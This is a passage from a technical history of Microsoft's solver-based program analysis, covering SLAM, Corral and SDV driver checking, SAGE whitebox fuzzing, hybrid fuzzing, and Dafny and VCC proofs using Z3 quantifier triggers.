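before line 1:   y + 1 == y + 2   and  not (a > 0)
```

The substitution in the last step is the one used to compute weakest preconditions. Z3 finds that the last line has no solution and returns an unsatisfiable core, a small set of conditions that cannot all be true. Here the core contains only "y + 1 == y + 2". That condition began as "x == y + 2" at line 4, so SLAM2 adds "x == y + 2" as a predicate. It ignores the condition on a, which had nothing to do with the contradiction.

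The new Boolean program has a variable b for this predicate. Lines 1 and 2 together make b false, and line 4 reaches the error only if b is true, so no error path remains. This also rules out the path that increments a, which SLAM2 never had to examine separately.

The original engine translated one statement at a time. After line 1 it would establish that b is false, but x differing from y + 2 does not determine whether x + 1 equals y + 2. After line 2, b would therefore be unknown, and the engine would need a second predicate, "x == y + 1", to exclude the error. SLAM2 translates consecutive statements together, which makes each step more precise and reduces the number of predicates.

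In a real driver, the missing predicate often concerns something other than the lock. Ball and colleagues give the example of a loop that acquires a lock on each pass and releases it inside the loop only if there is a packet to process. The loop repeats only if the packet count has changed. The first Boolean program does not track the count, so it contains a path that acquires the lock twice without releasing it in between. Once SLAM adds the predicate "the count has changed", it can show that the loop never repeats while the driver holds the lock.

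SLAM may keep finding new predicates indefinitely, or fail to find one that removes a false path, so SDV limits its time and memory. When Ball and colleagues checked 26 sample drivers against 64 rules, 1,546 of the 1,664 checks passed. In 885 of these, the driver had no sequence of calls that could reach the error, so SDV did not need the loop. It reported 32 errors, timed out on 64 checks and failed on 26. In the checks where the loop ran to a result, it took 5.6 iterations on average, and about eight predicates were enough at any point in the program. This supports the idea that the rules depend on only a small part of a driver's state.

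A driver could pass SDV and still contain errors, because the tool assumed that the driver had no stray pointers, analysed one thread at a time and, in 2006, treated machine integers as unbounded. SDV also raised false alarms. On a larger set of 126 drivers it produced 206 reports. Microsoft had investigated 65 of them, of which 53 were real errors and 12 were false alarms. Most false alarms came from the rules, the stubs or the harness.

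### SLAM2 and the false-alarm figures

SLAM predates Z3 and first used the Simplify solver. The licence did not allow Microsoft to ship Simplify, so in 2003 the team replaced it with its own solver, Zapato. SLAM2 used Z3 to check whether paths were feasible. Microsoft shipped SLAM2 in SDV 2.0, which came with the Windows 7 driver kit in September 2009.

Ball and colleagues tested SLAM2 on 69 WDM drivers with 83 rules, a total of 5,727 checks. They report that false alarms fell from 25.7% with the first version of SLAM to under 4%. They count inconclusive checks, such as timeouts, as false alarms as well as reports of defects that are not real. Their results also include a run of the old engine inside the new release, with the new rules and environment model:

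| | Old release, old engine | New release, old engine | New release, SLAM2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rules | 68 | 83 | 83 |
| Checks | 4,692 | 5,727 | 5,727 |
| Inconclusive checks | 6% | 2.1% | 3.3% |
| False defect reports | 31 of 157 (19.7%) | 51 of 564 (9.0%) | 2 of 512 (0.4%) |
| Sum of the two rates | 25.7% | about 11% | 3.7% |

The last row adds a share of all checks to a share of defect reports, so the sum is not a percentage of any single total. The row above it is more useful to a developer who has to read the reports. The rate had already fallen to about 11% before the engine changed (middle column). Better rules and a better environment model account for much of the improvement, although the two releases did not run the same set of checks.

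SLAM2 had more inconclusive checks than the old engine in the same release, possibly because its analysis was sounder. The old engine sometimes left real behaviour out of the Boolean program and so declared a rule proved without good grounds. In 64 checks, the old engine reported a pass where SLAM2 ran out of time or memory. Ball and colleagues believe many of those passes were unjustified, but they did not investigate each one.

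No one can say how much of the gain came from Z3, because no experiment changed only the solver. Along with the solver, the team changed how SLAM2 passed predicates to it and the axioms that described memory. They also rewrote the pointer analysis, changed how the engine abstracts statements and let it look for several contradictions in one path.

A separate test covered the Kernel-Mode Driver Framework (KMDF), a newer interface that does more of the work itself, so its drivers are smaller. SLAM2 was inconclusive on 2 of 5,202 checks, and none of its 271 defect reports was false, which gives the published figure of under 0.05%. But the old engine had the same results in the new release. In the previous release, 75 of its 300 reports had been false, so the gain came mainly from the rules and models.

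Both test suites included production drivers, sample drivers, and drivers in which Microsoft had deliberately planted defects, so the rates don't measure how often an outside developer would have seen a false alarm. The rates were good enough for Microsoft to require its own drivers to pass SDV before shipping them with Windows 7.

### Corral and its model of memory

With the Windows 8.1 release, Microsoft replaced SLAM with Corral, an engine that relies far more on the solver. Corral works on a version of the driver in Boogie, an intermediate language for verification tools, and does not build a Boolean program. It limits how many times each loop may run and uses Z3 to search for an execution within those limits that violates the rule.

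In a 2002 keynote that Microsoft quotes on the SLAM project page, Bill Gates said the company was building tools that could do "actual proof about the software". As well as finding defects, Corral can prove that a driver obeys a rule, but if a loop might run beyond Corral's limit, it reports only that it found no defects. *Powering the Static Driver Verifier using Corral* (Lal and Qadeer, 2014) explains that the most important result for the Static Driver Verifier (SDV) was a valid path to a defect. An early combination of SDV and Corral was fast, but it missed too many defects and raised too many false alarms. Lal and Qadeer made three changes to fix this, beginning with how memory was treated.

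C programs reach most of their data through pointers. The most faithful encoding represents all memory as one large array, but then any write might affect any later read, and the solver has to work out which addresses are equal. A faster encoding gives each type and each field of a data structure its own array, so that a write to one field cannot change another. Ordinary C code violates that assumption:

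```
x->f = 1;
inc(&x->f);             /* adds 1 to the integer at this address */
assert(x->f == 2);
```

The assertion is true in C. But with separate arrays, `inc` changes the array for integers while the assertion reads the array for field `f`, which still contains 1, so the engine reports a false alarm. Lal and Qadeer therefore merge two arrays when the program takes the address of a field, as it does here. They also merge the arrays of matching fields when one data structure contains all the fields of another at the same positions, which is common in drivers.

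This merging reduced the number of arrays by only 14%, so the engine stayed fast. In a small test of four drivers with 616 non-trivial checks, the single array left 242 inconclusive. Separate arrays left 19 and the merged version left 18, with nearly the same running time.

The new encoding also dropped SLAM's assumption that pointers supplied by Windows never refer to the same object. In one driver, a routine deletes the device object it finds through a field called `Self`. Windows always makes `Self` point back to the object that the routine received, but SDV's harness did not set this field. SLAM treated the two pointers as different and missed an error, while Corral checked the case where they were equal and found it.

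The same freedom can cause false alarms. In another driver, Corral reported that a routine completed one request twice, because two uninitialised fields might point to the same request. SDV's experts knew that the two requests were always distinct. The code looks much the same in both cases, so distinguishing a real bug from a false alarm requires knowledge of Windows.

### Integers or bit-vectors

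The second change concerned arithmetic. Bit-vectors are the accurate encoding for drivers, but they take a lot of computation because Z3 translates them into true/false logic. A 32-bit addition needs a sum bit and a carry bit at each position, and the usual encoding defines each pair with 14 clauses, or about 450 in all. The same addition over the integers is one equation for the simplex solver.

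Translation into bits also prevents the solver from using some shortcuts. For example, x < y, y < z and z < x contradict each other, which the arithmetic solver can detect by adding the three inequalities. After translation, the SAT core has to derive the contradiction from individual true/false variables.

A different weakness of the integer encoding is that it can cause false alarms about flags, the single bits of a number in which drivers store many settings. Drivers change flags with bitwise operations such as "and" and "or". SDV's integer encoding treated these operations as uninterpreted functions, so the solver could not infer that a flag was on after the driver had set it.

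Lal and Qadeer use bit-vectors only where the driver manipulates bits. Their tool marks the operands of bitwise operations as "preferably bit-vector" and marks pointers and the results of arithmetic as "must be integer". It then follows assignments and comparisons through the program, and if a value receives both marks, it stays an integer:

```
flags := flags | F2         flags becomes a bit-vector
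count := count + 5          count stays an integer
data  := data | F2          data stays an integer ...
data  := count              ... because it also receives count
```

The solver interprets the first operation exactly. It still treats the "or" on `data` as an unknown function, so a false alarm is still possible there. If the program compares `flags` with an integer, the tool converts the bits to an integer by adding the corresponding powers of two.

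On the four-driver test, using bit-vectors everywhere left 181 of the 616 checks inconclusive, and using them for ordinary arithmetic but not for pointers left 80. The selective method left 18, the same as using integers alone, and was slightly faster than integers, perhaps because its more accurate encoding gave the engine fewer impossible executions to explore. Lal and Qadeer noticed that Z3 slowed down dramatically when addresses were represented as bit-vectors, but left the reason for a separate investigation.

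The selective method does not detect overflow in ordinary arithmetic. In the midpoint program, for example, it would treat x + y as an unbounded integer and miss the wrap-around. Lal and Qadeer judged that unbounded integers were adequate for most of the arithmetic in drivers.

### Loop bounds

The third change was to the limits on loops. Corral's default was three passes, which is too few for many drivers. A common example is a loop that fills a table with the addresses of 28 routines. The engine can't reach any code after the loop until it has completed all 28 passes, so with a limit of three it misses every defect beyond that point. But a limit of 50 for every loop raised the number of inconclusive checks on the four-driver test from 18 to 43.

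Lal and Qadeer use Corral itself to estimate the smallest number of passes after which each loop can end. To keep this quick, they analyse one procedure at a time and replace the procedures it calls with rough summaries. They set the limit at the estimate plus three, so a loop that needs 15 passes gets 18. If a loop needs more than 50 passes, the engine simulates the first 50, gives arbitrary values to the variables that the loop changes, and continues with the code after it. These arbitrary values could cause false alarms, but Lal and Qadeer saw none.

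### The comparison on 59 hard drivers

Lal and Qadeer compared the engines on 59 drivers that the SDV team had selected as some of the hardest it had met in the field. With 180 rules, these gave 5,166 non-trivial checks, of which 1,033 involved a known defect. They had developed their techniques on a different set of drivers. The table also shows what happened when they removed individual changes:

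| Engine | False alarms | Missed defects | Inconclusive checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| SLAM | 10 | 181 | 430 |
| Corral with all three changes | 7 | 23 | 209 |
| Without bit-vectors | at least 67 | 23 | 237 |
| Without merged arrays | at least 65 | 23 | 218 |
| Without the shortcut after 50 passes | 8 | 33 | 202 |
| Without the shortcut or the loop estimates | 8 | 109 | 204 |
| Without any of the three changes | at least 108 | 110 | 203 |

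On the checks where both engines gave the same definite answer, Corral was 1.8 times faster than SLAM. The unmodified version in the last row was slightly faster still, but it raised at least 108 false alarms, so a faster engine alone would not have been enough. The merged arrays and the bit-vectors removed most of these false alarms, and the loop techniques accounted for nearly all of the reduction in missed defects.

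Corral found 158 more of the known defects than SLAM did. SLAM missed 88 of these because of its assumption about distinct pointers and 65 because it timed out. It missed the other five because of gaps or bugs that nobody investigated further. All seven of Corral's false alarms arose because it allowed two pointers to be equal when they never are in Windows.

Missed defects are hard to count because a defect that every tool misses does not appear in the total. SDV's testers also had to classify the reports by hand, which Lal and Qadeer call the hardest part of the experiment. The comparison is therefore good evidence that Corral was better than SLAM, but it does not measure how many defects remained in the drivers. As a precaution, the released version ran another engine, Yogi, whenever Corral reached no useful result.

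### Drivers without a model

SDV never covered all drivers. *Angelic Checking within Static Driver Verifier* (Lahiri, Lal and colleagues, 2020) reports that SDV had environment models for general-purpose, storage and network drivers, but not for audio, camera or file-system filter drivers. Building a model for a new class of driver took several weeks to several months of work with specialists. Microsoft also had to change existing models when it added new kinds of rules. For instance, many stubs returned a null pointer at random, which caused no problems until SDV began to check whether drivers used null pointers.

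Lahiri and colleagues tried to check drivers without a full model of the drivers' environment. Their "angelic" checks start from any procedure in the driver and look for an error. SDV suppresses the report if a reasonable assumption about the environment would rule the error out. For example, a procedure that frees one pointer and then writes through another fails if both point to the same memory. SDV does not report this, because it is reasonable to assume that the pointers differ. It does report a procedure that can free the same pointer twice whatever its callers do with their pointers.

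The team applied four such checks to nearly a thousand drivers inside Microsoft and found 112 confirmed bugs, all but one of them previously unknown. Sixty-eight of the bugs involved null pointers. The method suppressed tens of thousands of spurious error paths that would have made the results useless. It can also suppress a real error when the reasonable assumption is false.

### Retirement and CodeQL

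By 2020 Microsoft required developers to run SDV on any driver submitted for Windows Server certification. It later retired the tool. According to Microsoft's *SDV Deprecation Announcement*, SDV is not included in the driver kit for Windows 11 24H2 or in any kit newer than build 26017. Its replacement is CodeQL, which stores a program's code as a database that developers search with queries. They can search, for example, for calls to an outdated function or for places where memory could be used after it is freed.

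Microsoft gave several reasons for moving from SDV to CodeQL. It considered CodeQL queries simple to write, and outside developers could contribute their own. A dedicated team at GitHub, which Microsoft owns, already maintained the engine. CodeQL also worked on a broader set of driver projects than SDV and did not depend on Microsoft's build system. The company described the change as a way to balance its resources. These reasons concern upkeep and coverage, consistent with the burdens that Lahiri and colleagues had described. Microsoft did not claim that CodeQL was more accurate.

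It also acknowledged that CodeQL had "a ways to go" before it offered the same queries and user experience as SDV. The two tools use entirely different technology, so CodeQL could not read SDV's rules. Microsoft had converted the certification rules from Code Analysis, another of its older tools, but planned to convert the SDV rules later. CodeQL also could not yet run directly inside Visual Studio, the programming environment that many driver developers use.

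In 2026 CodeQL is part of driver certification for client and server versions of Windows. Microsoft requires all kernel-mode drivers except graphics drivers to pass a set of "must-fix" queries, which it says it chose because extensive testing produced "nearly zero false positives". It published no figures with that claim that would allow a comparison with SDV. Microsoft's *Run CodeQL Analysis on Windows Driver Code* also lists "must-run" queries. Developers have to submit the results, but a driver cannot fail because of them, since some of these queries raise false alarms.

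Developers can still run SDV from an older kit, and Microsoft still supports it for older products. Microsoft's *Supplemental Windows Driver CodeQL Queries* includes two newer queries that look for memory a driver uses after freeing it. One is precise but finds only some of these errors, while the other finds almost all of them but is less precise.

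## Finding security bugs in file parsers

Microsoft also used a solver to test parsers, which read and decode files such as images and documents. Unlike checking drivers with SDV, this didn't require a set of rules or a hand-written model of Windows. Godefroid (2020) reports in *Fuzzing* that Windows supports more than 360 file formats and contains millions of lines of code to handle them. Most of this code is in C or C++, where a mistake about sizes can cause a buffer overflow, in which the program writes past the end of the memory reserved for some data. An attacker who can trigger an overflow may be able to take over a computer by persuading its owner to open a single file.

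Testers look for such bugs by fuzzing, or running a program on many altered files and watching for crashes. The simplest kind, blackbox fuzzing, changes random bytes of a valid file, called the seed. It has found thousands of vulnerabilities, but it rarely produces the value needed to pass an exact comparison. If a program fails only when a 32-bit number in the file equals 10, a random value has about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of triggering the failure.

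Microsoft's SAGE (Scalable, Automated, Guided Execution) uses a solver to compute the right value. It runs the real program on Windows, so nobody has to model the environment, and it works on machine code, so it doesn't need the source. It needs no program-specific rules because it looks for general faults such as invalid memory accesses. *Automated Whitebox Fuzz Testing* (Godefroid, Levin and Molnar, 2008) describes an early version that used Disolver, another Microsoft solver, before SAGE switched to Z3.

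### From one file to the next

SAGE uses dynamic symbolic execution. It records a run of the program on an actual file, identifies which values depend on the file's bytes, and collects the condition at each branch determined by those values.

SAGE then picks a branch, keeps the conditions before it, negates the condition at the branch and passes them all to the solver. If the solver finds them satisfiable, its model contains the bytes of a new file. When the program reads that file, it should follow the old path up to the branch and then go the other way.

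In a 2012 article for ACM Queue, a magazine for software engineers, the three researchers illustrate this with a program that reads four bytes:

```
count := 0
if byte0 == 'b' then count := count + 1
if byte1 == 'a' then count := count + 1
if byte2 == 'd' then count := count + 1
if byte3 == '!' then count := count + 1
if count >= 4   then error()
```

Only the input "bad!" reaches the error, so random testing would need about 2³² tries on average. Suppose SAGE starts with the input "good", for which all four comparisons fail. Negating each condition in turn gives four queries:

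```
byte0 == 'b'                                                 -> bood
byte0 != 'b', byte1 == 'a'                                   -> gaod
byte0 != 'b', byte1 != 'a', byte2 == 'd'                     -> godd
byte0 != 'b', byte1 != 'a', byte2 != 'd', byte3 == '!'       -> goo!
```

Bytes that a query does not need to change keep their old values. SAGE runs the program on the new inputs and repeats the process. From "bood" it obtains "baod", then "badd" and finally "bad!", with one query for each branch. The program has 16 paths, and SAGE can explore them all with 15 queries, one for each path after the first.

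### Path explosion

A program with four independent branches has 16 paths, but one with 40 has about a trillion, and loops add more. This growth, called path explosion, makes a complete search of a large program impossible.

*Billions and Billions of Constraints* (Bounimova, Godefroid and Molnar, 2013) describes one run of a large Office application on a 47-kilobyte file. The program executed about 1.5 billion instructions, and SAGE generated 25,958 queries. Of these, 2,980 were satisfiable, and each produced a new file. The rest were unsatisfiable because the negated condition contradicted earlier ones. SAGE took 46 minutes to work through the recorded run and 16 minutes to solve the queries.

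Since working through a run takes so long, SAGE tries to get as many new files as possible from each one. Its generational search negates every condition in turn, as in the example above, whereas a depth-first search negates only the last condition it has not yet tried and so produces at most one file per run. SAGE then runs the program on all the new files, scores each by how much new code it reaches, and continues from the file with the highest score. To avoid repeating work, it negates only the conditions that come after the one it negated to produce that file.

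Godefroid and colleagues compared depth-first and generational search on a media parser, using the same seed and about ten hours for each. Depth-first search produced 18 files, none of which crashed the parser, and reached 244 blocks of code that the seed had not. Generational search produced 1,253 files from only six symbolic executions. Fifteen of the files crashed the parser, and the search reached 9,564 new blocks. The researchers warn that their experiments covered only two parsers.

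SAGE also discards conditions that are implied by others. For instance, a parser may read a byte from the file and count down from it to zero in a loop. If the byte is 50, the loop produces 50 conditions. SAGE keeps only two, that the byte is greater than 49 and that it is at most 50, because they imply the rest. In one search this technique reduced the number of conditions tenfold, and without it SAGE ran out of memory. However, it also stops SAGE from trying every possible number of passes through the loop, so SAGE can miss a bug that appears only after, say, exactly 17 passes.

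### Concrete values for hard operations

Some operations are too hard for the solver, or take too long. The version of SAGE in the 2008 experiments replaced the result of every multiplication, division and bitwise operation with the concrete value from the recorded run. This keeps the formula simple but can make it wrong:

```
file:             x = 6, y = 7, z = 3
program:          if x * y + z > 50 then A
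                  if x > 9          then B
recorded path:    42 + z <= 50   and   x <= 9
query:            42 + z <= 50   and   x > 9      -> x = 10
```

SAGE predicts that the program will skip A and reach B when it reads the new file. But x * y is now 70, so the program executes A first. Godefroid and colleagues call such a mismatch a divergence. In the runs where they measured divergences, these often affected more than 60% of the new files. Other causes included machine instructions that SAGE did not yet support and memory addresses that depended on the file.

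A wrong formula of this kind could invalidate a proof, but in SAGE it usually wastes only one test, and the unexpected path may contain a bug. SAGE gives a low score to a file that reaches no new code, so divergences do not stop its search. Depth-first search is less robust, and on one seed a divergence ended it after 18 minutes.

### SAGE's record at Microsoft

An early test of SAGE used a serious bug in the code that reads animated cursors. Microsoft had fixed the bug with an emergency patch in April 2007. The parser checked the length of the first header record in a file but not of any later ones. Blackbox fuzzing had missed the bug because all its seed files contained only one header record. SAGE also started from a file with one header record. After 7 hours 36 minutes and 7,706 test files, it changed another block's label to that of a header, and the resulting file crashed the parser.

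The researchers already knew about this bug, so the test shows only that SAGE could have found it. SAGE also found more than 30 new bugs in large shipped applications, which is stronger evidence. The results depended on the seed files it started from. For one media parser, all five valid files led to crashes, but only one of five made-up files did, and no single seed exposed every type of crash.

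Microsoft's Windows and Office groups later ran SAGE in their own testing laboratories. Bounimova and colleagues report three figures that are easy to misread:

| Figure | Period | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| More than 500 machine-years | 2007 to 2013 | Computer time for all of SAGE's work, including running test files |
| More than 3.4 billion constraints | From June 2010 | Queries that the solver processed, many of which produced no file |
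| About one third | Development of Windows 7 | SAGE's share of the bugs that file fuzzing found |

By 2020, according to Godefroid, the totals had reached more than 1,000 machine-years and about 10 billion constraints.

The one-third share excludes bugs that Microsoft found by other means, such as code review. Testers usually ran SAGE last, so its bugs were ones that blackbox fuzzing and static analysis had missed. This is good evidence that SAGE added to the other methods, but it does not show how many bugs SAGE would have found if run first, or how many more blackbox fuzzing would have found with the same extra machine time. Microsoft did not allow the researchers to publish the number of crashes, so outsiders cannot calculate the cost per bug.

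Z3 was rarely the bottleneck. Bounimova and colleagues analysed 130 million queries from about 300 applications. Z3 averaged one second or less per query in 99% of the symbolic executions, and a tenth of a second or less in 90%. One reason is that SAGE leaves out conditions that share no bytes with the negated condition, which often removes more than 90% of the formula. In the four-byte example, this would reduce every query to a single equation.

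Keeping SAGE running was a bigger problem. In one session, symbolic execution failed in 62% of 300 runs, and the team found that a common cause was a change in the compiler that built the programs. The team also had to find suitable settings for each new program by hand.

### Crashes without proofs

SAGE provides a file that reproduces each crash it reports, so developers do not have to decide whether the failure is real, as they did with many of SDV's reports. They still have to remove duplicates and judge whether an attacker could exploit each crash. In one set of experiments, 357 crashing files fell into 12 groups according to where the program failed.

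If SAGE finds no crash, however, the files it did not try may still cause one. In theory, a complete search would prove that no file up to a given size does. Godefroid gives the example of a function with only two paths, where a tool can prove there is no buffer overflow by exploring both. A real parser has far too many paths to explore them all. SAGE also leaves out some conditions and gets others wrong, so it can miss paths even when the solver's answers are correct.

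A test can run a faulty line of code without exposing the bug. Suppose a parser uses an unchecked byte from the file as an index into a table with 100 entries. A test with the value 5 passes, but the value 200 would follow the same path and read past the end of the table. To prove the path safe, a tool would have to show that no value of the byte causes a failure.

The absence of new crashes is not a reliable signal to stop either. In a 23-day session covering about 200 programs, the first few days were the most productive, but the number of new crash types peaked again on days 13 and 21.

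### Solver-based testing after SAGE

Microsoft also offered SAGE to customers through a cloud service, which it renamed Microsoft Security Risk Detection in 2017. The service ran several fuzzing tools in parallel. According to Microsoft Research's *Microsoft Security Risk Detection*, the company discontinued it on 25 June 2020 and replaced it with OneFuzz, a fuzzing platform that developers could run themselves. Microsoft explained that the industry was moving from audits by professional testers to automated tests by developers. Modern fuzzers relied on open-source tools that build checks for memory errors into a program during compilation.

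Microsoft's Edge and Windows teams were already using OneFuzz when the company released it as open source in September 2020 (Microsoft, 2020). In August 2023, Microsoft announced that it would archive the public version and concentrate on OneFuzz as an internal platform (Microsoft, 2023). As with SDV, Microsoft moved to tools that fitted more easily into developers' ordinary work. Its reasons did not concern the accuracy of SAGE or Z3.

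Ordinary fuzzing had also improved. AFL, a popular open-source fuzzer, measures which code each file reaches, as SAGE does, but uses no solver. It keeps any altered file that reaches new code and alters it further. This works well on the four-byte program because each correct byte reaches a new line. The fuzzer needs about 2,100 attempts on average to get from "good" to "bad!" if each attempt sets one random byte to a random value and always builds on the latest success. But if a program compares all four bytes in a single step, a partial match reaches no new code, so the fuzzer has no guidance and its odds are again about 1 in 2³². A solver still needs only one query.

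Hybrid fuzzers use a solver only where it is likely to help. *Adaptive and AI-Augmented Security Testing* (2026) describes how Driller, a hybrid fuzzer, starts symbolic execution when ordinary fuzzing has found no new code for a set period. *SysFuSS* (2026) applies the same idea to firmware, the software built into devices. On WolfBoot, fuzzing alone levelled off at about 1,500 of 2,500 branches after eight hours. Adding symbolic execution raised coverage to about 2,000 branches in a 36-hour test.

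The gain can be much smaller. In a test on an image-processing library, *ATLANTIS* (2025) found that symbolic execution increased branch coverage by about 9.5% after an hour of fuzzing. Both results measure coverage, and Godefroid and colleagues found no consistent link between new coverage and new crashes in their experiments. Godefroid also cautions that reproducible, statistically significant results are hard to obtain for hybrid fuzzing. The case for combining the methods is therefore strongest for programs with exact comparisons that random changes cannot pass. For complex text formats such as JavaScript, Godefroid considers neither random changes nor solvers very effective and recommends generating tests from a hand-written grammar.

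Solver-based testing is still used outside Microsoft. *Symbolic Execution in Practice* (2025) lists KLEE, an open-source tool from 2008 that can use Z3, among the most widely used symbolic execution frameworks. Solver-based testing also still has its old limits. *Hybrid Concolic Testing with Large Language Models for Guided Path Exploration* (2026) describes path explosion as a fundamental problem and notes that solvers have difficulty with non-linear arithmetic, floating-point numbers and complex text operations.

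Some researchers now use language models to get around these limits. *Large Language Model Powered Symbolic Execution* (2025) still divides a program into paths but gives the code of each path to a language model instead of translating it into a formula. Running the program can check any input the model generates. However, there is no such check if the model wrongly rules out a path as one that no input can follow, so any bug on that path is missed. *NEUROTESTGEN* (2026) still uses an SMT solver for paths that depend on numerical conditions, but a language model for those that depend on the meaning of the data.

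## Proving whole programs correct

SAGE can show that a parser fails on some file, but not that it never fails. Deductive verification aims to prove that a program meets its specification on every input, even if its loops can run any number of times. It uses verification conditions like the one for the midpoint program. The proof can cover far more than crashes, such as whether a search function finds the right entry.

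A function's precondition and postcondition together form its contract. The verifier checks each function separately, and at each call it uses only the called function's contract. This keeps each formula to roughly the size of one function, so the method can in principle handle very large programs. It also requires someone to write a contract for nearly every function.

Several verifiers use Boogie to produce their formulas. Boogie is both the intermediate language that Corral uses and a program that generates verification conditions. VCC, Microsoft's verifier for C, translates annotated C code into Boogie. Dafny, a programming language that Rustan Leino created at Microsoft Research, has built-in contracts and a verifier that also uses Boogie. Both verifiers normally send the resulting formulas to Z3.

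### A loop and its invariant

This Dafny method returns the largest element of an array:

```
method Max(a: array<int>) returns (m: int)
  requires a.Length > 0
  ensures forall k :: 0 <= k < a.Length ==> a[k] <= m
{
  m := a[0];
  var i := 1;
  while i < a.Length
    invariant 1 <= i <= a.Length
    invariant forall k :: 0 <= k < i ==> a[k] <= m
  {
    if a[i] > m { m := a[i]; }
    i := i + 1;
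  }
}
```

`forall k ::` means "for all k", and `==>` means "implies". The postcondition requires m to be at least as large as every element. The two-part invariant limits the range of i and requires m to be at least as large as every element the loop has visited.

The array can have any length, so Boogie cannot unroll the loop. It uses the invariant to split the proof into three formulas. Let n be the length of the array, and let Inv(i, m) stand for both parts of the invariant:

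```
entry:   n > 0                        =>  Inv(1, a[0])
pass:    Inv(i, m)  and  i < n        =>  Inv(i + 1, m2)
exit:    Inv(i, m)  and  not (i < n)  =>  for all k: 0 <= k < n => a[k] <= m

where m2 = a[i] if a[i] > m, and m2 = m otherwise
```

In the last two formulas, i and m can have any values, so a single proof of the "pass" formula covers every pass through the loop. The "exit" formula holds because the invariant limits i to at most n and the loop ends only when i is at least n. Therefore i equals n, and the second part of the invariant becomes the postcondition.

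Z3 receives the negation of each formula. For the second part of the invariant, the negated "pass" formula is roughly:

```
1 <= i < n
for all k:  0 <= k < i  =>  a[k] <= m
m2 = (if a[i] > m then a[i] else m)
0 <= j < i + 1   and   a[j] > m2
```

The last line introduces a position j where the invariant fails after the pass. Either j equals i or j is smaller. If j equals i, then a[j] is a[i], which cannot exceed m2. If j is smaller, the second line with k = j gives a[j] ≤ m, and m is at most m2. Both cases contradict the last line, so the answer is unsat.

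Dafny also checks that each array access is within bounds and that the loop ends. If the programmer leaves out the second part of the invariant, Dafny reports that the postcondition might not hold, even though the code is correct. Like the midpoint specification, this contract is weak, because it would accept the largest element plus one unless the programmer also required m to occur in the array.

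### Why program proofs contain quantifiers

In this example, the quantifiers come from the contract and the invariant. Many others come from the verifier's description of memory. Moskal (2009), in *Programming with Triggers*, gives the two basic axioms that VCC uses. H stands for the contents of memory, rd(H, p) for the value at address p, and wr(H, p, v) for the memory that results from writing v to p:

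```
for all H, p, v:                  rd(wr(H, p, v), p) = v
for all H, p, q, v:   p != q  =>  rd(wr(H, p, v), q) = rd(H, q)
```

A read from the address just written returns the new value, and a read from any other address returns the old one. Function calls add more quantifiers. If a function may change only addresses a and b, the verifier adds a frame condition, which relates the memory H0 before the call to the memory H1 after it:

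```
for all q:   rd(H0, q) = rd(H1, q)   or   q = a   or   q = b
```

Without the frame condition, the solver could not rule out that the call had changed everything. VCC's formulas also contain a few hundred other axioms about its verification method, according to *Deductive Verification of System Software in the Verisoft XT Project* (Beckert and Moskal, 2010).

### E-matching

E-matching is a heuristic for choosing instances of a quantified formula. Each formula has a pattern called a trigger. When a term that fits the trigger appears during the search, Z3 adds the corresponding instance of the formula.

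A suitable trigger for the invariant in `Max` is a[k]. The negated formula contains a[j], so Z3 adds the instance with k = j, which the proof needs. The formula also contains a[i], so Z3 adds an instance with k = i, which is harmless because its condition, i < i, is false.

The "E" stands for equality, because a term can match a trigger by being equal to a term of the right form. Beckert and Moskal illustrate this with a program that replaces the number at address x with its absolute value. If the number is negative, the memory afterwards is H1 = wr(H0, x, −rd(H0, x)). The assertion is violated if rd(H1, x) < 0. If the trigger for the first memory axiom is rd(wr(H, p, v), p), the term rd(H1, x) does not have that form but still matches, because H1 equals a term that begins with wr. Z3 adds the instance, which implies that the new value is the old one negated. The new value is therefore positive,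 which contradicts the violation. This holds for unbounded integers, but not for the smallest 32-bit integer, which has no positive counterpart.

A badly chosen trigger can make the search run forever. Suppose a programmer describes a sorted array by comparing neighbours:

```
for all k:      0 <= k < n - 1    =>  a[k] <= a[k+1]      trigger: a[k]
for all p, q:   0 <= p < q < n    =>  a[p] <= a[q]        trigger: a[p], a[q]
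```

With the first version, the term a[j] leads to an instance containing a[j+1], which matches the trigger again and produces a[j+2], and so on. Z3 may continue until it runs out of time. The second version describes the same arrays but creates no new array terms, so the matching stops. It also lets the solver compare distant elements in a single step.

A trigger can also be too narrow. Moskal gives the example of an axiom that the functions fst and snd return the two parts of a pair. If the trigger is pair(x, y), Z3 derives 0 = 1 from the assumption pair(0, a) = pair(1, a) and detects the contradiction. If the trigger is fst(pair(x, y)), Z3 misses the contradiction unless fst appears in some other statement. A proof could then succeed or fail because of an unrelated statement in the function being verified.

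Moskal treats triggers as a kind of programming language for controlling the solver. He reports that verification problems quickly became intractable for Z3 when nothing restricted the quantifier instances. *Identifying Overly Restrictive Matching Patterns in SMT-based Program Verifiers (Extended Version)* (Bugariu, Ter-Gabrielyan and Müller, 2023) points out that most deductive verifiers rely on E-matching. It presents an algorithm that constructs the missing terms a proof needs, which helps verifier developers find triggers that are too narrow.

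### Model-based instantiation

E-matching can help Z3 reach unsat, but it cannot establish that a quantified formula has a model. When no trigger matches, some instance that Z3 never tried might still be false. Model-based quantifier instantiation addresses this by testing a candidate model. For example:

```
f(0) = -1
for all x:   x > 0  =>  f(x) > 0
```

Z3 first finds a model for the part without quantifiers, perhaps one in which f always returns −1. It then searches for a value of x that makes the quantified formula false in this model, and finds x = 1. It adds the instance f(1) > 0 and builds a new model, in which f might return 1 for positive inputs and −1 for all others. No value of x makes the formula false in this model, so Z3 can answer sat. E-matching with the trigger f(x) would try only x = 0, and Z3 would have to answer unknown.

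In a program proof, a full model would be a reliable counterexample to the verification condition. But finding one can take too long when the formula contains hundreds of axioms, and Z3 may keep producing new candidates indefinitely. Beckert and Moskal report that VCC used only E-matching, for performance reasons.

### The Hyper-V project

Hyper-V is Microsoft's hypervisor, a layer of software that lets one computer run several operating systems. From 2007 to 2010, researchers from Microsoft and the German Verisoft XT project used VCC to verify some of its code. The hypervisor had about 100,000 lines of C, plus assembly code, and Microsoft was already shipping it with Windows Server 2008. The ultimate goal was to prove that Hyper-V correctly simulates the hardware for each guest operating system.

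Hyper-V's developers had not written it with verification in mind, and the project aimed to verify the code as shipped. Cohen, Dahlweid and colleagues (2009) explain in *VCC* that engineers added contracts and invariants directly to the C files as macros. An ordinary compiler removes the macros, so they do not affect the finished program. The researchers hoped that Microsoft's developers would eventually maintain the annotations along with the code.

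Engineers also attached invariants to data structures. In a simplified example, the record for a guest system has a "signalled" flag that may be on only while the guest is active. A function has to "unwrap" the record before changing it and "wrap" it afterwards. VCC lets the invariant be false in between but checks it again when the function wraps the record.

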